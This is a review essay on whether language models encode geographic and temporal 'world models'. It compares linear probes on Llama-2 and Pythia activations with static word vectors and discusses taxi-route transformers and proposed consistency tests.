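Most of this lead must come from the models' layers rather than from the way the models split names into tokens. Barenholtz tested this by probing the models' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. In Llama-2-7B, averaging these vectors over a name's tokens gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, close to the scores of the static vectors. The larger size of the activations also explains little of the lead. When he cut them down to 300 principal components, the size of a word vector, R² fell only from 0.88 to about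 0.86 for places and from 0.78 to 0.76 for people.

### One vector per place or person

Averaging the word vectors in "St. Peter's Basilica" mixes in associations with other people called Peter and with other basilicas. Konkol and colleagues had traced their largest errors to ambiguous names such as Kobe. A language model can learn what the whole name refers to, and Barenholtz wanted to know how much of its advantage over static vectors came from this.

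He used Wikipedia2Vec, a toolkit that learns static vectors for Wikipedia articles as well as for words. The city of Kobe and Kobe Bryant have separate articles, so each has its own vector. Like word vectors, these entity vectors do not depend on context, but each belongs to a place or person that is already identified. The next table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

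| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
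| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors predicted year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B, with a difference in R² of 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05), and beat Pythia by 0.07. This is the strongest result against treating an accurate probe as evidence of a timeline, because the entity vectors come from word associations, without any processing of context.

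The result for places is weaker. The entity vectors matched Pythia's R² and were 0.11 below Llama-2-7B's, but their typical error was 2,448 kilometres, about the distance from London to Istanbul. That is twice Pythia's error and more than three times Llama-2-7B's. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can lower it more than many small errors. Pythia probably made more very large errors than the entity vectors did, but was closer on most of the other places. Barenholtz describes the entity vectors' map as a blurred version of Llama-2's.

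The comparison also favours the entity vectors because Llama-2 has to infer which place or person a name refers to, while the researcher looks up the correct entity vector in advance. The vectors and the names also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz therefore calls the vectors an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's accuracy once someone has supplied the right entity. They don't show that Llama-2 reaches its accuracy in the same way.

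Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. These names are easier to decode than the rest, so the scores in the table are higher than they would be for all the names. On places without an entity vector, Llama-2-7B's R² was 0.70 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude, and GloVe's was 0.34 and 0.28. The gap between the two was about as wide as on places with entity vectors, so the selection does not seem to favour either kind of input.

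### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

A model can locate places better by assigning more of them to the right country, or by placing them more accurately inside their countries. Only the second kind of improvement would help to answer the objection that the probe combines country labels. Barenholtz separated the two by calculating how much of the variance lies between groups:

η² = 1 − Σ(y − ȳ of its group)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

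Here y is a true latitude, longitude or year of death, and ȳ is a mean. With countries as the groups, η² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. With centuries as the groups, η² is 0.996 for year of death.

To measure the order within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the estimates and the true values, then correlated the remainders. He did the same with continents and centuries. The table gives latitude first and longitude second.

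| Input to the probe | Within continents | Within countries | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Average of the true country | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | – |

Llama-2-7B ordered places within a continent far better than GloVe did, but not as well as someone who knew only each place's country would have. Its ordering was weak within countries and almost absent within centuries. Barenholtz concluded that the language models' lead comes mostly from coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also improve.

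He supported this with a second calculation, replacing each of Llama-2-7B's estimates with the average estimate for the place's true country. This raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries raised it from 0.78 to 0.94. The differences between estimates within a group therefore reduced accuracy overall.

A blurred but genuine map would give some of the same results, however. Averaging the estimates for a country cancels random errors whatever produced them. The correlations within groups would also be low, because the errors are large compared with the size of a group. Suppose that each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and express everything as a share of the total variance. The variance within groups is W = 1 − η² and the variance of the errors is E = 1 − R². The expected correlation within groups is then

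r = √[W / (W + E)]

For year of death in Llama-2-7B, W is 0.004 and E is 0.22, so r should be about 0.13, close to the observed 0.12. An accurate timeline blurred by errors of this size would look almost the same as the one Barenholtz found, so the lack of order within centuries is not evidence against an accurate timeline. The formula gives 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, but the observed values are 0.35 and 0.23. The calculation is rough because real errors are not independent of one another, but it suggests that Llama-2-7B's estimates are less orderly within countries than those from a uniformly blurred map would be.

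### Removing the country or century from the activations

Word vectors and activations can produce similar scores even if they carry different information. To measure the overlap, Barenholtz fitted a linear formula that predicts a name's activation from its static vector, then subtracted the prediction from the activation and fitted a new probe to the remainder.

The subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death, depending on the word vectors used. In two controls, Barenholtz removed the same amount of variance along random directions or assigned the static vectors to the wrong names, and the scores barely fell.

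The overlap could be only the identity of the country or century. He therefore removed from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from each name's country or century, which is roughly the same as subtracting the average activation of its group. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance for places and less than 4% for people. R² fell to 0.01 or below for every quantity in both models.

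That fall sounds decisive, but a model with perfect coordinates would show it too. Take an invented model whose only activation for a city is a tenth of its latitude, and subtract the average for each country:

| City | True latitude | Activation | After subtraction | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 60.4 | 6.04 | 0.025 | 52.2 |
| Oslo | 59.9 | 5.99 | −0.025 | 51.7 |
| Milan | 45.5 | 4.55 | 0.18 | 53.7 |
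| Rome | 41.9 | 4.19 | −0.18 | 50.1 |

Before the subtraction, a probe would have located all four cities exactly. Afterwards, it places Milan north of Bergen and R² falls to about 0.02, although the order within each country is still correct. For the real places, only 3 to 4% of the variance lies within countries, so R² after this step could not have exceeded about 0.04 even if the activations had contained a perfect map.

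A new probe fitted to Llama-2-7B's activations after the country averages were removed had a within-country correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the probe on the full activations. This is probably because nearly all the variance is between countries, so a probe on the full activations mainly learns to put countries in the right place. Without the country averages, a probe can improve its fit only by ordering places within countries. The activations therefore contain considerably more information about local order than the probe on the full activations recovered.

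The weights that best order places within countries differ from those that best locate the countries themselves. If the model had a single latitude axis, one set of weights might be expected to do both. Different amounts of noise at the two scales could also make the weights differ, so this is at most a hint that the model has no such axis.

Barenholtz then removed the part of the remainder that static vectors could predict beyond the group. Llama-2-7B's correlations fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions of the same variance. Word vectors thus account for some of the model's local order, but most of it remained. Entity vectors might account for more, since they order places within countries better than averaged words do. For people's names, the already weak correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

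### Whole continents and periods left out

When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time in 2023, most of the missing countries still had neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz therefore left out a whole continent at a time. The table gives the median error in degrees, latitude first.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
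| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |

With random splits, Llama-2-7B's median errors were 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. With the Americas left out, its typical longitude error was about 150 degrees, enough to move Chicago east to the longitude of Kandahar, Afghanistan. These errors were calculated without treating longitude as a loop, so they can exceed 180 degrees, the farthest apart two places can be in longitude. Pythia's median error for Oceania was 181 degrees.

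R² over all five continents was below zero for every input. With Llama-2-7B it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and with the entity vectors it was −0.03 and −0.68. A probe that always guessed the average of the other four continents would also score below zero, because R² compares its guesses with the average of all five. The negative values therefore show that little useful information carried over, not that the estimates were systematically wrong.

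The test weakens one argument for a map, that probes can place names they were not fitted on, but it can't rule a map out. The Americas and Oceania lie at the western and eastern ends of the range of longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate beyond its training data. Waves like those of Karkada and colleagues would cause errors there even if the activations were in perfect geographic order.

For the historical figures, Barenholtz divided the dates of death into five blocks of about 7,000 people each and left out one block at a time. The errors are in years.

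| Period left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |

Decoding held up better for time than for place. R² over all the blocks was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but it was below zero for all the static vectors. The entity vectors scored −0.27, although they had nearly matched the language models on the random split.

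The three middle blocks have training data on both sides, and Llama-2-7B's errors there were close to its 101-year error with random splits. These blocks are a fairly easy test, though. Guessing 1492 for everyone who died between 1386 and 1599 would be off by at most 107 years, while the probe's median error was 108. The probe found roughly the right period but could not have dated many individuals accurately within it. It was off by centuries on the earliest and latest blocks, which required extrapolating beyond its training data.

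### Which words track latitude and longitude

To find out what a probe on word vectors might use, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words, leaving out country names, geographic terms and words that occur in several place names. For each word, he measured the similarity between its GloVe vector and the averaged vector of each of 33,500 places, then correlated these similarities with the places' coordinates.

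The words associated with eastern longitudes included the British spellings "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". The western words included the American universities "ucla", "purdue" and "baylor", and the Californian city "anaheim". The southern words included "mozambican", "madagascar", "australians" and the tropical disease "dengue". The northern words, which included "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar", were harder to interpret.

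British spelling is only indirectly related to longitude. It is common in writing about Britain, India and Australia, which all lie east of the United States, and English text about these places supplies many of the names in the data. A probe that gave weight to such words would correctly separate Sydney from San Diego, but the words would not help it place Dublin west of Delhi. The strongest correlations for single words were about 0.45. Barenholtz picked the most extreme words out of thousands, so the list illustrates what the probe could use but does not show what it did use.

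He tested that more directly by removing groups of words. For each group, he found the directions its vectors span in GloVe, at most 20 of the 300, and erased them from every place's vector before refitting the probe. For comparison, he did the same with 200 random word sets of similar size and frequency.

| Words removed | Fall in R², latitude | Fall in R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (random: 0.032) | 0.091 (random: 0.055) |
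| Regions and continents | 0.053 (random: 0.022) | 0.037 (random: 0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (random: 0.008) | 0.004 (random: 0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (random: 0.020) | 0.017 (random: 0.029) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (random: 0.007) | 0.005 (random: 0.013) |

Removing country names lowered R² the most, which fits the finding that the probes mainly sort places into countries. Most of the signal still remained, since R² had been 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude before the removal. Removing culture and language words lowered R² no more than removing random words, although Barenholtz argues that places in a region share this kind of vocabulary. The information may be spread so widely over the vocabulary that no one group of words is essential. Karkada and colleagues found something similar for the months, whose order survived without any direct co-occurrences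 between them.

Compass words made little difference either. Gatti and colleagues had derived a rough north–south axis from the vectors for "North" and "South", but a fitted probe can evidently also get latitude from other information.

### Larger models

The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and he acknowledges that the strongest claims concern much larger models, which may encode more than a coarse sorting. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, the 70B model was only modestly better than the 7B model, and hardly better at placing countries left out when the probe was fitted. These results make a sharp change with size unlikely for those models, but not for newer ones with far more training.

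No one appears to have published a rerun of the static baselines on a larger model, or a direct reply to Barenholtz. Garg comes closest, by comparing spelling with the 70B model. The probes' clearest advantage over spelling was on the release dates of songs, films and books, and it held up when Garg allowed for uncertainty in the spelling score. Barenholtz's experiments do not cover these dates, and testing whether the probes also have an advantage over word associations would require static vectors for individual songs and films.

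Some maps from newer models have been published without a comparison to static word vectors. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, includes a map decoded from Qwen3-1.7B. On cities left out of the fitting, its R² was 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. Averaged Wikipedia2Vec word vectors scored 0.61 and 0.66 on Barenholtz's places. The lists of places differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but their similarity shows why Barenholtz asks researchers to report every decoding result alongside the result for static vectors on the same items.

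Tests that use prompts instead of probes also find that models identify countries much better than cities. *GPSBench* (2026) measured how well models identify a place from its coordinates. Every model had city-level accuracy below 25%. Across all models, about 93% of answers missed the city, but about 80% of those wrong answers still named the right country. In another task, models had to supply a city's missing coordinate from its name and the other coordinate. On average, they came within 0.1 degrees, or roughly 11 kilometres, 8.3% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 12.4% of the time.

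*GPSBench* takes this as evidence that models rely on general geographic knowledge and not on memorised lists of coordinates. It also reports that shifting the coordinates by 10 metres to 1 kilometre hardly changed accuracy. This is not a very strict test, because a shift of a kilometre rarely moves a point out of a city. The results fit Barenholtz's picture of coarse sorting. However, naming the city at a given point is a different task from decoding a point from a name, and a model could fail at one while its activations supported the other.

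An averaged static word vector produces no text, so researchers cannot edit it to change a model's answer, as Heinzerling and Inui did with Llama-2-13B's prediction of Karl Popper's birth year. Barenholtz therefore makes no claims about causal or behavioural evidence, and says that his results do not show that language models lack internal models of the world.

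## Internal map or text statistics: the positions and their tests, 2023 to 2026

In their October 2023 abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or "a world model", meaning a coherent model of the process that produced their training text. They concluded that the models learn "literal world models", but they now claim less. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

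In the version published in 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark use weaker wording about what the representations amount to, concluding that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model" and that the question needs further investigation. They add in the introduction that representations of place and time are not a causal model of how the world changes, although such a model would need them. They still call the space and time neurons very strong evidence that the models use this information.

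In *muddles about models*, a newsletter post about the first version, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that "Correlations aren't causal, semantic models" and pointed out that researchers had already extracted rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017. He also doubted that large language models did this better than the older techniques. Barenholtz's comparison has since shown that Llama-2 locates places more precisely than static vectors. But Marcus's main objection was that something counts as a model only if the system can use it for other purposes, such as navigation.

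The computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on *Rebooting AI*, suggested a way to test whether Llama-2 uses the map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from it. The map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. If the model uses those positions, its answers about distances should contain the same errors, and Davis was willing to bet at long odds that they don't.

Suppose a probe places Pittsburgh 30 degrees too far east, in the Atlantic at 50 degrees west. That point is about 2,000 kilometres from New York instead of 500, and about 3,500 from Lisbon instead of 5,900. If the model gave these wrong distances, they would be hard to explain without an internal map. Correct distances would be more ambiguous, because the error may be in the probe. Noise in the activations and the penalty on large weights both pull a probe's estimates towards the average of its training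 data, which lies east of Pittsburgh. The model could represent the city's position more accurately than the probe recovers it, or it could have memorised the distances.

Davis also objected that the decoded longitude runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees instead of closing into a loop. That line comes from the coordinates the researchers supplied. Linear probes can also recover points on a globe, so the missing loop is weak evidence about the model.

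Barenholtz holds that, without further tests, "a probe result is consistent with both readings", a representation of the world or a store of word associations. He regards static vectors as a floor, since language models learn from more text and take context into account. The models' advantage over static vectors could therefore come from richer associations or from something different in kind. The difficulty is that "richer associations" has no obvious upper limit, so any improvement in accuracy could be attributed to them unless someone specifies what associations can't do. Barenholtz does give example cases, such as a place whose described location conflicts with its name.

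Karkada and colleagues also trace the geometry to word statistics but interpret it more favourably. In their discussion, they remark that language models "develop a form of perceptual grounding", meaning that the models acquire some of the structure of perception. Their example is that models trained only on text arrange hues in a colour wheel. They did not test the claim about grounding.

### Origin and function

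The choice between an internal map and text statistics seems to assume that a structure can't be both. One argument against that assumption goes as follows:

1. The location of a place affects what people write about it. They mention it with its neighbours and describe it with the same rivers, weather and languages.
2. What people write shapes the vectors that a model learns.
3. The arrangement of places on the ground is therefore one of the causes of the arrangement of the vectors, and this is why a probe can recover locations.
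4. Something works as a map if its arrangement matches the terrain and its user relies on that match. How the arrangement came about does not matter.
5. So an origin in word statistics does not show that the vectors are not a map.

The evidence for the first premise goes back to 2009. Karkada and colleagues proved a version of the second premise for static word vectors, but their argument for language models relies on similarities between language models and those vectors. The fourth premise follows a view in philosophy, which *World Modeling in Transformers* also adopts, that requires structural isomorphism and exploitation. On this view, a map learned only from text is still a map if the model uses it.

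Grid cells, neurons that encode position in the brains of mammals, fire in patterns that resemble a few overlapping waves. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a network would form similar patterns if it learned to predict an animal's next position from its past routes. If so, learning from sequences could produce a spatial code in animals as well as in language models.

Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world through perception and action could reject the fourth premise. On that view, a map represents Rome only if it has the right kind of connection to Rome. The third premise supplies a causal connection, but it runs through other people's writing. Marcus could accept all the premises. He wants a model that can answer new questions reliably, which is a stricter version of the requirement that the user rely on the map.

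The reply is that the same argument applies to a table of associations. If a table records how often each city appears with "fjord", "vineyard", "monsoon" and thousands of other words, a weighted sum of a city's row can estimate its latitude, and neighbouring cities have similar rows. But a program that chooses the next word by looking up one entry at a time never compares two rows, so it doesn't use the geographic arrangement in the table.

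This reply is correct, but the origin of the arrangement does not settle whether the model uses it. A model that does should be able to answer questions about pairs of places that no text mentions together, where a lookup would fail. The 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset form about 783 million pairs, and no collection of text gives the distance for all of them. Two coordinates per place, or 79,170 numbers, would determine every distance.

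### A transformer trained on taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a case in which the true map is known exactly. They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of an origin, a destination and a compass direction for each move. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next item in a sequence, without any ordinary text or coordinates.

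One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths through a network with slightly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection.

Vafa and colleagues argued that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has an internal map. For example, suppose two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can also allow the same next move but differ in which moves are legal much later.

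They therefore introduced tests based on longer sequences. In the compression test, if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations for both. In the distinction test, if two routes lead to different situations, the model should accept a continuation that is legal for only one of them after that route but not after the other. In a separate test, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest.

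| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of moves | Detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

A perfect model would score 1 on compression and distinction, and all its routes would stay valid. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The map contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the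 street map.

In 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* examined the activations of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. From these activations, 99.6% of the intersections could be identified with at least 90% accuracy. The study then edited the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the move that reached the destination from the new position. It never did so without an edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used the features of a random intersection.

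A specific change of position produced a specific change in behaviour, so the model had a street map and used it. This kind of evidence is missing for cities in text-trained models. The model's errors came mostly from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and on long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. Another intersection's signal can then become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there.

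Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. The recovery was only partial, but it supports the explanation. The compression test also appears to measure something other than the map. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although they could still decode the correct intersection at the end of both routes almost every time.

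In the models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, only 13% and 17% of intersections met the 90% standard, and these models almost never completed a route with detours. Vafa and colleagues reported probe accuracy above 90% for the same kind of model, but that figure is an average over examples, whereas the later percentages are shares of intersections and come from a different decoding method. Vafa and colleagues' criticism therefore holds up better for these models than for the random-walk model.

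The taxi case complicates both sides of the argument about text, because accurate probes and nearly perfect predictions did not guarantee a good map, and incoherent answers did not rule one out. In the useful map, intersection features group mainly by which moves are legal and less by distance, rather than forming a grid of latitudes and longitudes. A separate direction signal guides the taxi to its destination. A language model might similarly work with "in Ohio" or "near Cleveland" and never use degrees. The analogy is limited because taxi routes obey the street network exactly, while writing follows geography only loosely.

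### Tests that could separate the readings

If a language model works from positions, its behaviour should differ from that of a model with word associations alone in at least five situations:

| Situation | With positions | With associations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Places within one country | Roughly in the right order | Weak order, because they share most of their vocabulary |
| A region missing from the probe's training data | Estimates extend the map | Estimates drift towards regions with similar vocabulary |
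| A place whose description conflicts with its name | The estimate follows the description | The estimate follows the words |
| Distances and routes | Answers fit one another, even when wrong | Answers fit for pairs that texts often discuss |
| An edit to one place's position | All answers that depend on position change together | A few answers change, or all get worse |

Probes have already produced results for countries and missing continents, and researchers have edited dates more successfully than places. The other two situations need more explanation.

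When a place's name and description conflict, the wording of the prompt affects what a test can show. If a prompt describes "New Stockholm, on the coast of Kenya", even averaged static vectors would shift towards Africa because of the word "Kenya". A stricter test would use two sentences with exactly the same words, such as "Velda is in Kenya and Tormil is in Norway" and "Tormil is in Kenya and Velda is in Norway". The averaged vectors are identical, so a language model that moved Velda between Kenya and Norway would have to use context to connect each invented name with the right country. It could still pass using only country labels, so the researcher would also have to ask about distances or directions within Kenya.

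A model's estimates of the distances between cities can be tested for consistency without knowing the true distances. Ten cities have 45 distances between them, but on a globe of known size these depend on only 17 numbers, because each city has two coordinates and the three numbers that describe a rotation of the whole globe don't affect any distance. If a model's 45 answers fit some arrangement of the cities, even a wrong one, the model probably works from positions. Memorised distances could be accurate for famous pairs but contradict one another elsewhere. This test improves on Davis's proposal because it doesn't assume that the probe has found the positions the model uses.

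An equivalent test for chronology is to have a model compare three people's birth dates, two at a time. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are contradictory, such as A born before B, B before C and C before A. A model that guessed would contradict itself a quarter of the time, and one that used a single date for each person never would. Consistent answers could still come from memorised years, so they would show that the model has dates but not that it has arranged them on a timeline.

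Early evidence suggested that language models answered such questions poorly. In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their models "had trouble answering basic spatial and temporal relations questions". The published discussion omits this remark, although it bears directly on whether the models can use the information the probes found. A year later, Llama-3-8B performed close to chance when comparing latitudes, but not when comparing dates.

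Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on a small spatial puzzle, in which three people sit in three seats and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. When two sets of statements leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 out of 1 for this consistency. Llama-2-70B solved 77% and scored 0.08. These models are now old, and the positions came from the prompt, so the results are not direct evidence about remembered geography. They show that a model can answer one type of question correctly and still answer another inconsistently.

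In 2026, models that reasoned before answering gave accurate coordinates for objects in the night sky, even though probes decoded those positions poorly. Such a model could write down the coordinates of two cities from memory and calculate the distance, so its answers would be consistent however its activations were arranged. A test of an internal map should therefore also require immediate answers. Chu and colleagues found that models trained on location vectors did better in unseen city districts, but this does not provide such a test because those models received coordinates as input.

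### Why order within countries is weak

Barenholtz found that vectors ordered places weakly within countries, even for Llama-2-7B. This appears to count against the account of Karkada and colleagues. If the association between places falls smoothly with distance, vectors should put places in order within a country as well as between countries.

Part of the answer may be that a probe fitted to the whole world can lose local order even when the activations contain it. Take the simplified case of places spread evenly around a loop of longitude λ, with vectors made of perfect waves. A probe that adds up the first five waves, as in the derivation of Karkada and colleagues, accounts for 89% of the variance in longitude. The table shows what it does to three Ukrainian cities:

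| City | True longitude | Estimate from five waves | First wave, sin λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivne | 26.3° E | 32.3° E | 0.44 |
| Kyiv | 30.5° E | 32.5° E | 0.51 |
| Donetsk | 37.8° E | 32.4° E | 0.61 |

The probe puts all three cities at almost the same longitude, with Kyiv slightly too far east, because its estimate rises in steps as one travels around the globe, with flat stretches between steep ones. On a flat stretch, even slight noise can change the cities' order. The correct order is still recoverable, since the first wave alone gives it.

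A probe fitted to order places within countries could use it. That agrees with Barenholtz's finding that the order improved considerably when he removed the country averages and fitted a new probe. It may also explain why the order was weaker than random errors alone would produce. But real activations contain many more than ten components, as well as noise and unrelated information, so the calculation shows only that weak local order is compatible with a smooth map.

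The other possibility is that association drops at borders instead of falling smoothly with distance. Lille is about 95 kilometres from Brussels and 200 from Paris. Distance alone would make Lille occur with Brussels more often, relative to chance, than with Paris, but French politics, railways and football probably have the opposite effect. If borders matter more than distance, word vectors would mostly encode which country a place is in, and the weak order within countries would be a real property of the vectors.

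Researchers could check this without a language model by plotting association against distance twice, once for pairs of places in the same country and once for pairs on opposite sides of a border. Matching curves would support the smooth account, while a high, flat curve for places in the same country would support country labels. In 2012, Louwerse and colleagues made a map from Arabic texts on which Iraqi and Iranian cities formed separate groups, which suggests that borders have some effect.
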